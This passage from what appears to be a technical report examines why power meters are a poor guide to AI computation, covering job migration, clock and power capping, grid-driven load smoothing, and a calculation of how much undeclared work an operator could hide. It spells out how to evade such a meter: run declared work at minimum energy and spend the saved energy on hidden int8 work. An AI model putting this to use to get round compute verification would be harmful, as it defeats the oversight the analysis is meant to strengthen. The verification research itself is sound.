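| Both hosts | 238 W | 133 W | 17.50 kWh | 2.10 kWh |

Host 1's record looks like a job that finished after 40 hours, and host 2's looks like a new job that ran for 60 hours. Neither record contains all of A's 2.1 kilowatt-hours. The meter above both hosts records all of it, but combines it with B's consumption and the idle power, and nothing in the reading identifies A's share. That meter's reading also drops by 44% at hour 40, although both tenants keep computing at the same rate. A verifier who treated power as a direct measure of computation would conclude that nearly half the work had stopped.

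Moving a job between different server models adds another error. If host 2 were a model on which A's job ran at the same speed but added 28 watts, the job would use 2.52 kilowatt-hours in total. Dividing that total by host 1's energy per operation would overstate the computation by 20%. The verifier has to divide the energy used on each host by that host's own energy per operation, then add the results.

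If host 2 were in another city, no single meter would cover both parts of the job. To recover the total, someone would need both sites' electricity records and would have to know that the two parts belonged to the same job.

### Whether AI jobs move in the same way

The large clouds mostly do not migrate GPU machines live. According to its documentation, Google Cloud requires customers to set VMs with GPUs to stop for host maintenance, with an optional restart afterwards. Customers get 60 minutes' notice for most GPUs and 10 minutes for the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra machines. VMs with TPUs, Google's own AI chips, cannot migrate live either. According to an older Google Cloud page, *Handling GPU host maintenance events*, maintenance happens about once every two weeks. More than 90% of VMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud can migrate live, but not those in the N series, which contains the GPU machines.

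A verifier could not assume that every GPU tenant stays on one server. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* documents live migration of VMs that use its virtual GPUs, on hypervisors from VMware and others. A cloud operator using that software can move GPU tenants while they run.

Training jobs can also move by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to resume. They save checkpoints regularly because hardware fails often. *Agora* (2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A job can usually restart from its checkpoint on different servers, so a sudden drop in a host's power is poor evidence that the training has ended.

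*Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler that Microsoft built for a worldwide fleet of hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which can interrupt any job and resume it on other servers, in another data centre or in another region. The GPUs in a training job constantly exchange results, and if one stopped halfway through an exchange, the others would wait for it forever. Singularity therefore adds two numbers to the regular exchanges. One indicates whether any GPU's program has been ordered to stop, and the other counts how many programs have acknowledged the order. Once all have, the GPUs pause together, within two training steps.

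The system then saves the program's state and the GPU memory in use, storing one copy of any data duplicated across GPUs, and uploads this checkpoint to remote storage. It saves the program's state with CRIU, an open-source tool. *Task Migration at Scale Using CRIU* (Marmol and Tucker, 2018) describes Google's use of the same tool on ordinary containers facing eviction or maintenance. The new servers download the checkpoint and continue from the same instruction, so no work is lost.

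In Shukla and colleagues' tests on V100 GPUs, moving a job between two sets of 16 GPUs took 28 to 64 seconds. Moving an eight-billion-parameter language model on 32 GPUs took 141 seconds, 98 of them for the transfer to and from storage. A utility meter that records 15-minute totals would barely register such a short interruption. Even a meter with one-minute readings might show only a brief dip if another job took over the vacated GPUs at once.

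Singularity can also shrink a job without changing the customer's program. If the scheduler cuts a job from 16 GPUs to 8, the program still has 16 workers, but each pair takes turns on one GPU. Each training step takes about twice as long, plus an overhead of less than 3% for most models. The job's power would presumably fall by about half, while the customer's logs would still list 16 workers. The job also performs slightly fewer operations, because workers that share a GPU carry out some identical updates once instead of twice.

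*Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that schedulers on shared clusters lend one user's idle GPUs to another user's training job and reclaim them when the first user submits work. They commonly make these decisions about once a minute. Inference can also displace training when user demand rises. *ModelLess* (2026) lends groups of GPUs to lower-priority inference work and takes them back within seconds. A GPU in such a cluster could draw high power all day while working for several tenants in turn.

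The largest training runs probably move less than this. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a workload study of a cluster dedicated to developing language models, reports that large jobs held most of the GPUs for days or weeks. It suggests that the cluster could start pausing them at checkpoints to let short jobs run. A job that fills most of a cluster also has few other servers to move to.

### Training on several sites at once

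A large run can instead occupy several sites at once. *CrossPipe* (2025) cites limits on local power supply and the risk of outages as reasons to spread training over several data centres, which also spreads the electricity demand. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft can also use the network to move other AI workloads between sites, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of power for computing equipment and lists OpenAI and Microsoft as its likely users. A meter there could therefore record the combined power use of two companies and still cover only part of one training run.

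Microsoft's account describes the purpose of its network but gives no measurements of a training run across both sites. The published experiments are mostly much smaller. *GeoPipe* (2025) used a test system of 64 AI chips in three data centres. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small language model on three supercomputers, and training continued when individual sites dropped out. Communication added only 6% overhead, but the model predicted text less well than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.7 against 28.2.

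*From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes work with larger models, in which three US nuclear-weapons laboratories continued the training of existing Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each site kept its own share of the data and exchanged only model weights with a central server. The laboratories later used the same software on classified machines, whose records an outside verifier would be very unlikely to see.

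Microsoft runs both of its sites and could combine their records itself, but when training is spread across separate institutions, there may be no one who can. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes training on GPUs that belong to many institutions, sit behind firewalls, run incompatible software, and have no single operator. To add up the records, a verifier would have to obtain them from each institution and reconcile their formats.

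### The records a monitor needs beside the meter

To reassemble a job's energy, a monitor adds up its stays on different hosts:

job energy = sum over all stays of (average power attributed to the job on that host × length of the stay).

The meters measure only each host's total power, so the monitor also needs a placement log that lists the hosts and GPUs each job used and the time of each start, stop and change of size. It also needs a record of which meter measures which host.

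The job needs an identifier that stays the same wherever it runs. A training run that restarts from a checkpoint may appear in the scheduler's records under a new job number, so someone has to record which checkpoint it started from. Separate sites would have to agree on a common identifier in advance.

The meters and the placement log must also have matching clocks. Strunk and Dargie did this on a small scale, synchronising their servers over the network and using timestamps to pair each migration with its power readings. How closely the clocks must agree depends on how often jobs move. If a job moves once in 100 hours, a one-minute error in the recorded time of the move misattributes less than 0.02% of the energy. If jobs change GPUs every five minutes, the same error affects a fifth of a job's time on each GPU. Google Cloud warns that a VM's clock can jump forward by up to five seconds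 during a live migration, so it is a poor choice for timing moves.

The operator produces most of these records, and its customers can confirm only some of them. Google Cloud records each live migration in the VM's logs. Microsoft does not notify customers in the Azure portal about live migrations that need no reboot, but customers can query for them. Under Singularity, the customer's program runs as if it had not been moved.

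Meters can expose some false entries in the log. If the log lists a host as empty while the host's meter shows several kilowatts above idle, the log is wrong or incomplete. A real move should lower the power at one host and raise it at another at about the same time, unless other jobs fill the gap. But the readings would still fit the log if an operator swapped the names of two tenants with similar loads, or listed one developer's training run as two unrelated jobs.

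Bills offer a partial check, because Singularity charges customers for the GPU time they actually use, and a customer has reason to dispute an overcharge. A registry where developers declare their workloads would give the verifier another account to compare with the operator's, but a developer and an operator who cooperate could still make the two agree.

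## How clock speed, power caps and load smoothing change a GPU's draw

The same computation can use different amounts of energy, even when the job stays on one server with its own meter. Operators slow chips down to save electricity or to fit more servers onto a power feed, and chips slow themselves down when they reach a power limit. Operators of large training clusters also even out their electricity use to avoid disturbing the grid. These are ordinary engineering measures, but they make a power reading a poorer guide to how much a chip has computed.

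### How clock speed and voltage determine power

Part of a chip's power, called dynamic power, comes from its transistors switching on and off. It is approximately

dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Activity is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, capacitance reflects how much electric charge it takes to switch them, and frequency is the number of cycles per second. The rest is static power, which comes mostly from current that leaks through the transistors whether or not they switch. A GPU's memory also draws some power that does not depend on the computing cores' speed.

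Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) changes a chip's clock speed and voltage together. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, so a chip with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage. If the clock slows by 20%, a chip that is busy with arithmetic does about 20% less work per second, but its dynamic power falls by more than 20% because the voltage has fallen too.

Suppose a GPU draws 100 watts of static power and 300 watts of dynamic power at full clock. The operator can reduce its average draw by slowing the clock or by leaving the chip waiting some of the time. The last column gives the energy needed for the work the GPU does in one second at full speed.

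| Setting | Average power | Work done | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clock, always busy | 400 W | 100% | 400 J |
| 80% clock at 90% voltage, always busy | 294 W | 80% | 368 J |
| Full clock, busy 65% of the time | 295 W | 65% | 454 J |

The last two settings have nearly the same average power, but the slower clock does 23% more work. A verifier who subtracted the static power and assumed the full-clock energy per operation would estimate 65% in both cases and miss almost a fifth of the computation done at the slower clock. A fast meter on this one GPU could distinguish the two settings, because the slower clock draws a steady 294 watts while the other setting alternates between 400 and 100. A meter covering hundreds of GPUs that wait at different times would record a nearly constant total under either setting.

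Slowing a GPU down can save only a limited amount of energy, because the voltage has a minimum and the GPU draws static power for longer when a job runs slowly. At 20% of full clock speed and 70% of full voltage, the GPU in the example would draw 129 watts but need 647 joules for the same work, far more than at full speed.

Power also varies at a fixed clock speed because the activity term depends on the numbers the chip processes. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of up to 100 watts between random and constant input values on GPUs rated at 700 watts. Random values make more transistors switch for the same number of operations.

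### Locking the clock and capping the power

Operators mainly control a GPU's draw through frequency locking, which fixes the clock speed, or power capping, which sets a limit in watts. A capped GPU lowers its own clock speed when its draw exceeds the limit. Patel, Choukse and colleagues tested both methods on Microsoft servers with eight A100s each in *POLCA* (2023), and expanded the work in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024).

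The training measurements come from fine-tuning three existing language models, each for at least five minutes on one server, with GPU power recorded every 100 milliseconds. For two of the models, power reached or exceeded the GPUs' rating during computation. For all three, it dropped at the end of each training step, when the GPUs waited for each other and exchanged results. It fell to 75% of the rating for one model, 50% for another, and 20%, the idle level, for the third. This regular rise and fall, known as the training cadence, repeats with each step, which can last about a second.

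Locking the clock at a lower speed cut the server's peak power by 22% for two of the models and slowed training by 10%. If average power also fell by 22%, each operation used about 13% less energy. Power capping mostly lowered the peaks and left the low points unchanged, so power swung less. It also made performance more variable, because a cap takes effect only after the draw has exceeded it.

Inference has a different power pattern. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, and this intense arithmetic often pushes a GPU above its rated power, usually for less than a second. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and spends much of this phase fetching data from memory at a lower, steadier power. In the tests, the initial spike sometimes exceeded the power cap. Locking the clock reduced peak power by up to 20% and speed by at most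 7%. A poster about the work, *GPU Power Management Enables Rapid Deployment of Large Language Models* (2024), puts the result at about 2.4 times better than a proportional trade between power and speed.

### Why cloud providers oversubscribe power

A data centre has a fixed power budget, set by its electrical equipment and its contract with the utility. Providers normally reserve enough for every server to draw its rated power at once. This leaves power unused, since servers rarely all peak together and may never reach their ratings. Patel and colleagues note that an eight-A100 server is rated at 6,500 watts, but theirs never drew more than 5,700. Under power oversubscription, a provider installs more servers than the budget could supply if they all peaked together, and relies on frequency locking or power capping to prevent an overload.

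Whether this is practical depends on the servers' workload. Patel and colleagues compared a large cloud provider's production training and inference clusters.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power, as a share of the power reserved | 97% | 79% |
| Largest rise within two seconds, as a share of the power reserved | 37.5% | 9% |
| Typical pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |

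A training cluster leaves only 3% of its reserved power unused at peak, because its GPUs are all heavily loaded at the same time. In an inference cluster, requests reach servers at different times, so the power spikes partly cancel out and 21% remains unused.

POLCA, which Patel and colleagues designed, uses this spare power in inference clusters. It reads the total power of a row of 40 servers every two seconds. When the row reaches 80% of its reserved power, POLCA slows the GPUs running low-priority work to 1,275 megahertz. At 89%, it slows them further, to 1,110 megahertz, and then slows the high-priority GPUs to 1,305 megahertz if necessary. If the row reaches 100%, an emergency brake slows every GPU to 288 megahertz, which almost stops the work.

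The 89% threshold leaves room for power to rise before slow controls take effect. A tenant's VM usually controls its GPUs directly, so the provider cannot use the GPU driver's fast controls and has to send commands through the server's management controller. These commands can take up to 40 seconds, and in that time an inference cluster's power rose by as much as 11.8% of the reserved amount. The emergency brake takes five seconds, and the backup power supplies can tolerate an overload for about ten.

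In a simulation based on six weeks of production data, POLCA allowed 30% more servers without using the emergency brake, and it slowed low-priority work by less than 2%. The result depends on the simulated mix of tasks, and Patel and colleagues expect operators to adjust the thresholds as workloads change.

Providers of ordinary cloud servers also often do not know what their tenants are running or how much a slowdown would matter to them. In *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms*, Kumbhare, Azimi and colleagues propose predicting which VMs run performance-critical work and how heavily each will use the hardware. They report that this doubled power oversubscription on Microsoft's Azure cloud with minimal effect on critical work.

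Under a system like POLCA, one tenant's GPUs can slow down because other tenants in the row have become busier. This changes the tenant's energy per operation even though its program is the same. Tenants with access to the driver can also change the clock speed themselves. To convert energy into operations, a verifier therefore needs a record of each GPU's clock speed over time, in addition to the placement log. The operator would normally supply the clock-speed record.

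Oversubscription also makes a site's power capacity a less reliable guide to how many chips it holds. An inference site run like the simulated one would hold 30% more servers than its reserved power suggests. The error should be small for a dedicated training cluster, because it has little spare power for extra servers.

### Caps and clocks on newer GPUs

Ujeniya and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which have nearly the same computing cores but different memory. They capped power at 200 to 700 watts in steps of 100 and ran each benchmark 50 times per GPU at every setting. For large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in AI training, each step between 500 and 700 watts increased speed by only about 10%. A GPU capped at 500 watts would therefore keep about 83% of its full speed on 71% of the power, which is about 14% less energy per operation. The benchmark used a higher-precision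 number format than AI training normally does, so the exact saving may differ in training.

Very tight caps can lower energy efficiency instead of raising it. The memory's clock stays fixed when the cap changes, and the H200's faster memory uses a larger share of the power budget. A 200-watt cap left too little power for the H200's computing cores, and its energy efficiency on the matrix benchmark dropped.

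The H200 also exceeded the 200-watt cap in a test that mainly moved data, drawing about 250 watts on average. A setting in the operator's log is therefore weaker evidence of a GPU's draw than a measurement. Draw also varies between chips of the same model, as one H200's memory consistently used about 10% more power than the others'.

Caps have even less effect on a GPU that spends its time waiting for memory. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran five language models of about four billion parameters on an H200. When the models generated answers one at a time, or up to 32 short answers together, the GPU drew 147 to 292 watts, and changing the cap between 280 and 700 watts altered the speed by less than 3%. The cap mattered only when the GPU generated many long answers together, where a 280-watt cap slowed some models by up to 44%.

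Locking the clock cut the energy used to generate answers of up to about 4,000 tokens by 20% to 32%, whereas the power cap saved none. One model kept at least 95% of its speed when Ma and colleagues lowered the clock from 1,980 to 390 megahertz, because the slower cores used time when they would otherwise have been idle. A fivefold reduction in the clock lowered power by a factor of only about 1.5, since much of the draw does not depend on the clock. In this case the GPU did almost the same work at very different clock speeds and power levels, so an observer could not have told from either reading how much it computed.

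The software that Ma and colleagues used left the GPU idle more than half the time, waiting for its next instruction. Inference systems with shorter gaps probably couldn't lower the clock as far without losing speed. Training large models consists mostly of heavy arithmetic, so a lower clock or a binding power cap does slow it, as it did for matrix multiplication.

*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) states that power caps on NVIDIA's newer B200 can take effect far faster than the 40 seconds that POLCA had to allow for. However, the B200 figure is for commands sent through the driver, while POLCA's is for commands sent from outside it on an older chip. Patel and colleagues had already reported delays of only a few milliseconds through the driver. A provider whose tenants control the driver would still need a faster outside route.

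### Why synchronised training can disturb the grid

The training cadence becomes a much larger problem when tens of thousands of GPUs follow it in step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, estimates that a data centre's draw can then swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. It reports that most of the variation in a large training job on H100 servers was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second.

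Power grids have natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of them can build up a large oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. Choukse and colleagues give three frequency ranges for these oscillations. Below about 1 cycle per second, distant parts of a grid can oscillate against each other along the transmission lines between them. Between 1 and 2.5 cycles per second, generators in the same plant or neighbouring plants can oscillate against each other. From about 7 cycles per second upwards, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth, which may damage them over time.

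The measured training load overlaps the two lower ranges. Choukse and colleagues cite a precedent from January 2019, when the output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by around 200 megawatts and set off an oscillation in the grid. The oscillation stopped only after the operators disconnected the plant. It caused no serious disruption, but a large training job could produce a bigger swing and keep it up for weeks.

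Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data centre's draw rises or falls and how much it varies over short periods. They can also restrict swings at particular frequencies, for example between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second. The range has to be wide because the frequency of the swings changes with the model and the hardware.

### Filler work, GPU controls and stored energy

Operators can flatten the load by giving GPUs other work when they would otherwise wait. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that monitors each GPU's activity and starts extra matrix multiplications when activity falls below a set level. Filling the gaps with useful work would waste less energy, but the GPU would have to save and restore its state each time, which takes too long. Firefly could raise a GPU's draw to its rated power and slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many CPU cores to process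 power data every millisecond.

NVIDIA and Microsoft moved part of the load smoothing into the GPU. The GB200, which combines GPUs with a CPU, has a feature that enforces a minimum power level and limits how fast the draw can change. According to the Microsoft blog post *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), the feature barely affects training but uses extra energy, and it may not satisfy the strictest utilities.

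Batteries or capacitors waste much less energy, but they add cost and take up space. They charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot, so the power supplied to the rack varies less than the load inside it. BrijeshW suggests using stored energy for the regular swings, and the software and GPU controls for starts, stops and when the storage runs out.

The later GB300 combines these methods, as NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains. A power cap that rises gradually prevents a sudden jump when a job starts. During training, capacitors in the rack's power supplies absorb fast power swings. When a job stops, the GPUs keep burning power in a special mode, then reduce it slowly if no work resumes. Operators can adjust these settings.

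In NVIDIA's own test of the new power supplies, on a single GB200 rack training a language model, peak draw from the grid fell by 30% and the rapid swings largely disappeared. The capacitors hold only 65 joules per GPU, enough to supply an extra 250 watts for about a quarter of a second, so slower swings need larger storage or filler work. Other engineers continued to work on the problem in 2026, for instance in *EasyRider* and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*.

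### How smoothing changes a power record

Clock speed, power caps and load smoothing affect a meter's readings in different ways. Suppose each training step lasts one second, and a GPU draws 1,000 watts during 0.7 seconds of computing and 400 watts during 0.3 seconds of communication.

| Smoothing method | Power at the GPU | Power on the supply cable | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 W, then 400 W | 1,000 W, then 400 W | 820 J |
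| Ideal energy storage | 1,000 W, then 400 W | 820 W throughout | 820 J |
| Filler work up to 900 W | 1,000 W, then 900 W | 1,000 W, then 900 W | 970 J |
| Filler work up to 1,000 W | 1,000 W throughout | 1,000 W throughout | 1,000 J |

Ideal storage would remove the repeating power swing from the supply cable without changing the total energy. A verifier could still estimate computation from long-run energy as well as before, apart from the small losses of real storage, but could no longer use the swing as a sign of training. The storage would have to hold 126 joules per GPU, about twice what NVIDIA's capacitors hold, so in this example some of the swing would remain visible with a GB300 power supply.

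Filler work that holds the draw at 1,000 watts also raises the energy used in each step by 22%, and a verifier unaware of the filler would overestimate the training by that amount. Even a perfect count of operations would include Firefly's matrix multiplications, because they are real arithmetic, though they contribute nothing to the model. A lower clock would lead the verifier to underestimate the training, because each operation uses less energy than the verifier expects.

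Filler computation can also look like training when power is recorded infrequently. On the Brookhaven server, Latif and colleagues ran a stress test that repeatedly multiplied matrices on the GPUs. It drew a median of 7.97 kilowatts, compared with 7.92 for training a language model. With only one meter reading a minute, it would be hard to tell the two apart.

Gradual starts and stops can also hide job restarts and replacements. If the GPUs keep drawing power after a job is interrupted, the power record may not dip before the job restarts from a checkpoint or another job takes its place. A verifier could then no longer use such dips to check the operator's placement log.

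When stored energy smooths the load, the meter's position greatly affects what it can record. NVIDIA's capacitors sit in the rack's power supplies, so the fluctuations continue on the wiring between the supplies and the GPUs. A sensor there could still record the cadence, but it would require access to the inside of the rack. Moving the meter closer does not help when filler work smooths the load, because the GPU's own draw has changed.

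## How much undeclared computation a power meter cannot rule out

Because energy per operation varies, an operator can hide undeclared work behind an ordinary power reading. It runs its declared work with as little energy as it can, then uses the energy it saved for undeclared work. The total energy is the same as if the declared work had used more energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work an operator could hide this way, using measurements they made on NVIDIA A100s.

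β (beta) is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a meter reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed. If the verifier has only the meter and the number format of the declared work, β is 1.16 in the worst case, which is more than the machine could do at full speed. Further knowledge lowers β to 0.059, but no verifier can yet obtain all of that knowledge.

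### What the verifier knows and what the operator controls

Suppose an operator declares that a GPU performed a certain number of operations during an observation period. A verifier with a power meter outside the chip checks whether the energy used fits the declaration. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate, that the operator cannot tamper with it, and that the declared work ran. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed, the GPU's idle state and any other work on the machine.

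A power meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran, because an operator could skip it and use the energy for something else. One way to check is re-execution, running the declared work again on trusted hardware and comparing the results. Repeating everything would double the computation, so a verifier would normally repeat only some parts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The company records intermediate results between groups of the model's layers and sends the customer digital fingerprints of them, so it cannot change the records later. The customer then picks some layers and training steps, and a protected area of a processor recomputes them.

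*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires both that the results match and that nobody could feasibly produce a convincing declaration without doing the work. An operator might, for example, join segments of different training runs and present them as a single run.

Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the hardware executes, whatever its number format. In their main case, the declared work uses fp16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in AI training, and the hidden work uses int8, an 8-bit integer format that takes the least energy per operation of any an A100 offers. They measure both relative to the machine's capacity in the declared format. For an A100, that capacity is its peak fp16 speed of 312 trillion operations per second multiplied by the length of the period. The ratio for hidden work, β, can exceed 1 because int8 runs at up to 624 trillion operations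 per second.

β is not an estimate of what the operator did. A reading that leaves room for 1.16 machines' worth of hidden work is equally consistent with none.

### The energy limit

The energy used over the period is

energy = D × (energy per declared operation) + U × (energy per undeclared operation) + overhead energy,

where D is the number of declared operations and U the number of undeclared ones. The verifier knows D and the total, but for the other quantities it knows only a range of possible values.

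A power-meter check raises an alarm only if the metered energy exceeds the most that an honest operator could have used. This maximum is the energy the declared work would use at its highest plausible energy per operation, rₘₐₓ, plus the highest plausible overhead. A low reading raises no alarm, because hidden work can only add energy.

To hide as much as possible, the operator runs the declared work at the lowest energy per operation, rₘᵢₙ, keeps the overhead to a minimum, and chooses hidden work with the lowest possible cost, rᵤ. The energy saved on the declared work and the overhead then pays for the hidden work:

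U ≤ [(rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) × D + ΔE₀] / rᵤ.

ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy. Dividing both sides by the machine's capacity turns this into a limit on the hidden fraction:

energy limit = s × h + b.

Here h is the declared utilisation, the share of capacity used by declared work. The slope s is (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) / rᵤ, the uncertainty in the energy used by a declared operation divided by the energy used by a hidden one. The constant b is ΔP₀ / (rᵤ × F), where ΔP₀ is the overhead range in watts and F is the peak speed in the declared format. It represents the work an operator could hide in the overhead alone, even if they declared none.

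The verifier's uncertainty about declared work therefore gives the operator more room to hide computation as the amount of declared work grows. Better information about the declared work reduces s but does not change rᵤ, because the operator by definition discloses nothing about the hidden work.

### The capacity limit and the worst case

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. Declared work that takes up a share h of the capacity occupies at least that share of the period, which leaves 1 − h for anything else. If the hidden format runs γ (gamma) times as fast as the declared one, then

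capacity limit = γ × (1 − h).

For int8 work hidden behind declared fp16 work on an A100, γ is 2. A machine that spends half its time on declared work could therefore perform as many int8 operations in the other half as it could fp16 operations in the whole period.

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits. The energy limit rises with h and the capacity limit falls, so the operator can hide most where they are equal. Setting s × h + b equal to γ × (1 − h) gives the most favourable utilisation, h\*, and the worst case, β\*:

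h\* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

β\* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

This holds as long as b is smaller than γ. If b is at least γ, the uncertainty about overhead alone would be large enough to hide everything an idle machine could do, and β\* would equal γ.

The A100 measurements give the following values. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule, so a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each draw one watt.

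| Quantity | Meaning | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| rₘᵢₙ to rₘₐₓ | Energy per declared fp16 operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| rᵤ | Lowest energy for one additional int8 operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | Range of overhead power | 41.2 W |
| F | Peak fp16 speed | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ | Peak int8 speed divided by peak fp16 speed | 2 |
| s | (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 | 2.14 |
| b | 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) | 0.26 |

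With these values, h\* is 0.42 and β\* is 1.16. At a utilisation of 0.42, the declared work averages 131 trillion operations per second. The 1.09 pJ range in its energy per operation could hide about 143 watts of undeclared use, and the overhead range could hide another 41. Together, these 184 watts could power about 361 trillion undeclared int8 operations per second, which would just fit into the remaining 58% of the time.

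The formula assumes the operator can reach the most favorable end of every range at once, which a real GPU may not allow. For the measured ranges, the true worst case lies between 0.41 of capacity, which a test schedule hid, and 1.16. The published peak speeds also favor the operator. The researchers' own matrix programs reached 247 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 308 trillion in int8, and with those speeds β\* would be 0.91.

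### How Kimpson and colleagues measured the values

The energy readings came from the GPU's built-in counter. Because NVIDIA's sensors update slowly, each calculation was repeated for about 1.5 seconds, and the median of several runs was used. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers often lengthen their tests in this way.

Energy per declared operation was measured by multiplying square matrices with 2,048 rows. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, which can be calculated from the matrix size without a counter on the chip. The tests covered all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. Energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ across the fp16 tests and from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ across all formats, so the result of 1.16 depends on the verifier being able to confirm the format.

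To measure the overhead, they recorded the idle GPU's power draw five times in each of five states: before any program had started using it, with a program loaded, with data loaded as well, immediately after heavy work, and after a minute of cooling. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, a spread of 33.3 watts. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction widened the spread to 41.2 watts.

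The draw after heavy work fell from 96.2 to 76.5 watts over the five readings. The analysis uses the peak because an operator could deliberately leave a GPU in that state. Using the median for each state would narrow the range to 23.9 watts but lower β\* only to about 1.11, because most of the room for undeclared computation comes from the declared work.

A different test measured the energy of hidden work. In each ten-second window, the GPU did the same fp16 work for three seconds, then did a varying amount of extra work, then idled. Total energy rose linearly with the extra work, by 0.53 pJ per int8 operation and 0.77 pJ per fp16 operation. Allowing for statistical error lowers these figures to 0.51 and 0.76 pJ.

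Dividing total energy by the number of operations would have added 0.26 pJ to the int8 figure and 0.39 pJ to the fp16 figure. That average includes idle power, which the GPU would draw even without the hidden work. A verifier who used the average would therefore overestimate the energy that hidden work adds and underestimate how much hidden work could go undetected.

### What makes an operation use more or less energy

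Kimpson and colleagues split the energy per operation into four factors. To measure each one, they varied it while holding the others fixed, except for voltage, which they could not control.

| Factor | What changed | Highest energy divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | From 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating-point numbers | 13.5 |
| Data values | From all zeros to patterns that flip every bit | 1.88 |
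| Memory locality | From data kept in the chip's cache to data fetched from main memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Not measured | About 1.5 (assumed) |

The product of the three measured factors is 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold spread across all 60 tests. The factors therefore act almost independently, and an operator who controls several of them can combine their effects.

Multiplying zeros uses little energy because few transistors switch. The test data that used the most energy alternated between two opposite bit patterns, so every bit of the input changed at each step. Ordinary random numbers used nearly as much energy as this artificial pattern, so real training data probably sit near the top of the range too. Energy use falls to the bottom of the range only with data such as zeros, which make the declared work useless. Counting operations in a given format would not show that the work was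 useless.

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) report a similar effect in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*. An A100's power varied by up to 67% when the same program multiplied matrices of the same size with different values. Power also depended on the position of the values and how many of them were distinct.

Memory locality had little effect because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. A fetch from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as one from memory on the chip, so Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect for programs that fetch data constantly. The effect can also be larger for matrix multiplication on newer chips. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large multiplication on NVIDIA's B200 with standard software. Rewriting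 the program to do the same multiplication cut total energy by 5.5%.

The entry for voltage is the weakest because it rests on an assumption. Kimpson and colleagues could not fix the clock speed on the computing cluster, where it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz, so they assumed that frequency scaling can move the voltage by about 10% in either direction. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, energy could vary by a factor of (1.1 / 0.9)², or about 1.5.

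*Going green* (Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues, 2022) varied the clock speed of a 250-watt A100. The voltage stayed constant up to about 1,025 megahertz, 72% of the maximum clock speed, and then rose increasingly steeply. Running matrix multiplication 27.5% slower allowed 50.9% more operations per joule, although part of this gain may come from changes to the program's other settings. For six radio-astronomy programs, slowing the clock to 1,035 megahertz increased the work done per joule by 49% to 114%. *GreenLLM* (2025) found a similar pattern when an A100 processed prompts for a language model, with energy use lowest at around 900 to 1,000 megahertz or slightly above. Assuming a 1.5-fold gain in work per joule is therefore reasonable for matrix multiplication, but 1.5 isn't a safe maximum for every program.

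The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ does not include this factor, because the clock speed barely changed during the tests. If a slower clock lowered the bottom of the range by a factor of 1.5, the formula would give a β\* of about 1.28. The real increase would be smaller, because declared work would take longer at the slower clock speed, leaving less time for hidden work.

### How further knowledge lowers the limit

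Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β\* would fall as the verifier learned more or made stronger assumptions. Each row of the table includes the information and assumptions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Value that changes | β\* |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading and confirmed fp16 format | None | 1.16 |
| Energy per declared operation, from re-execution at a known clock speed | rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
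| Hidden work is one of two tested AI workloads | rᵤ rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| GPU stays warm, with data loaded, throughout | ΔP₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |
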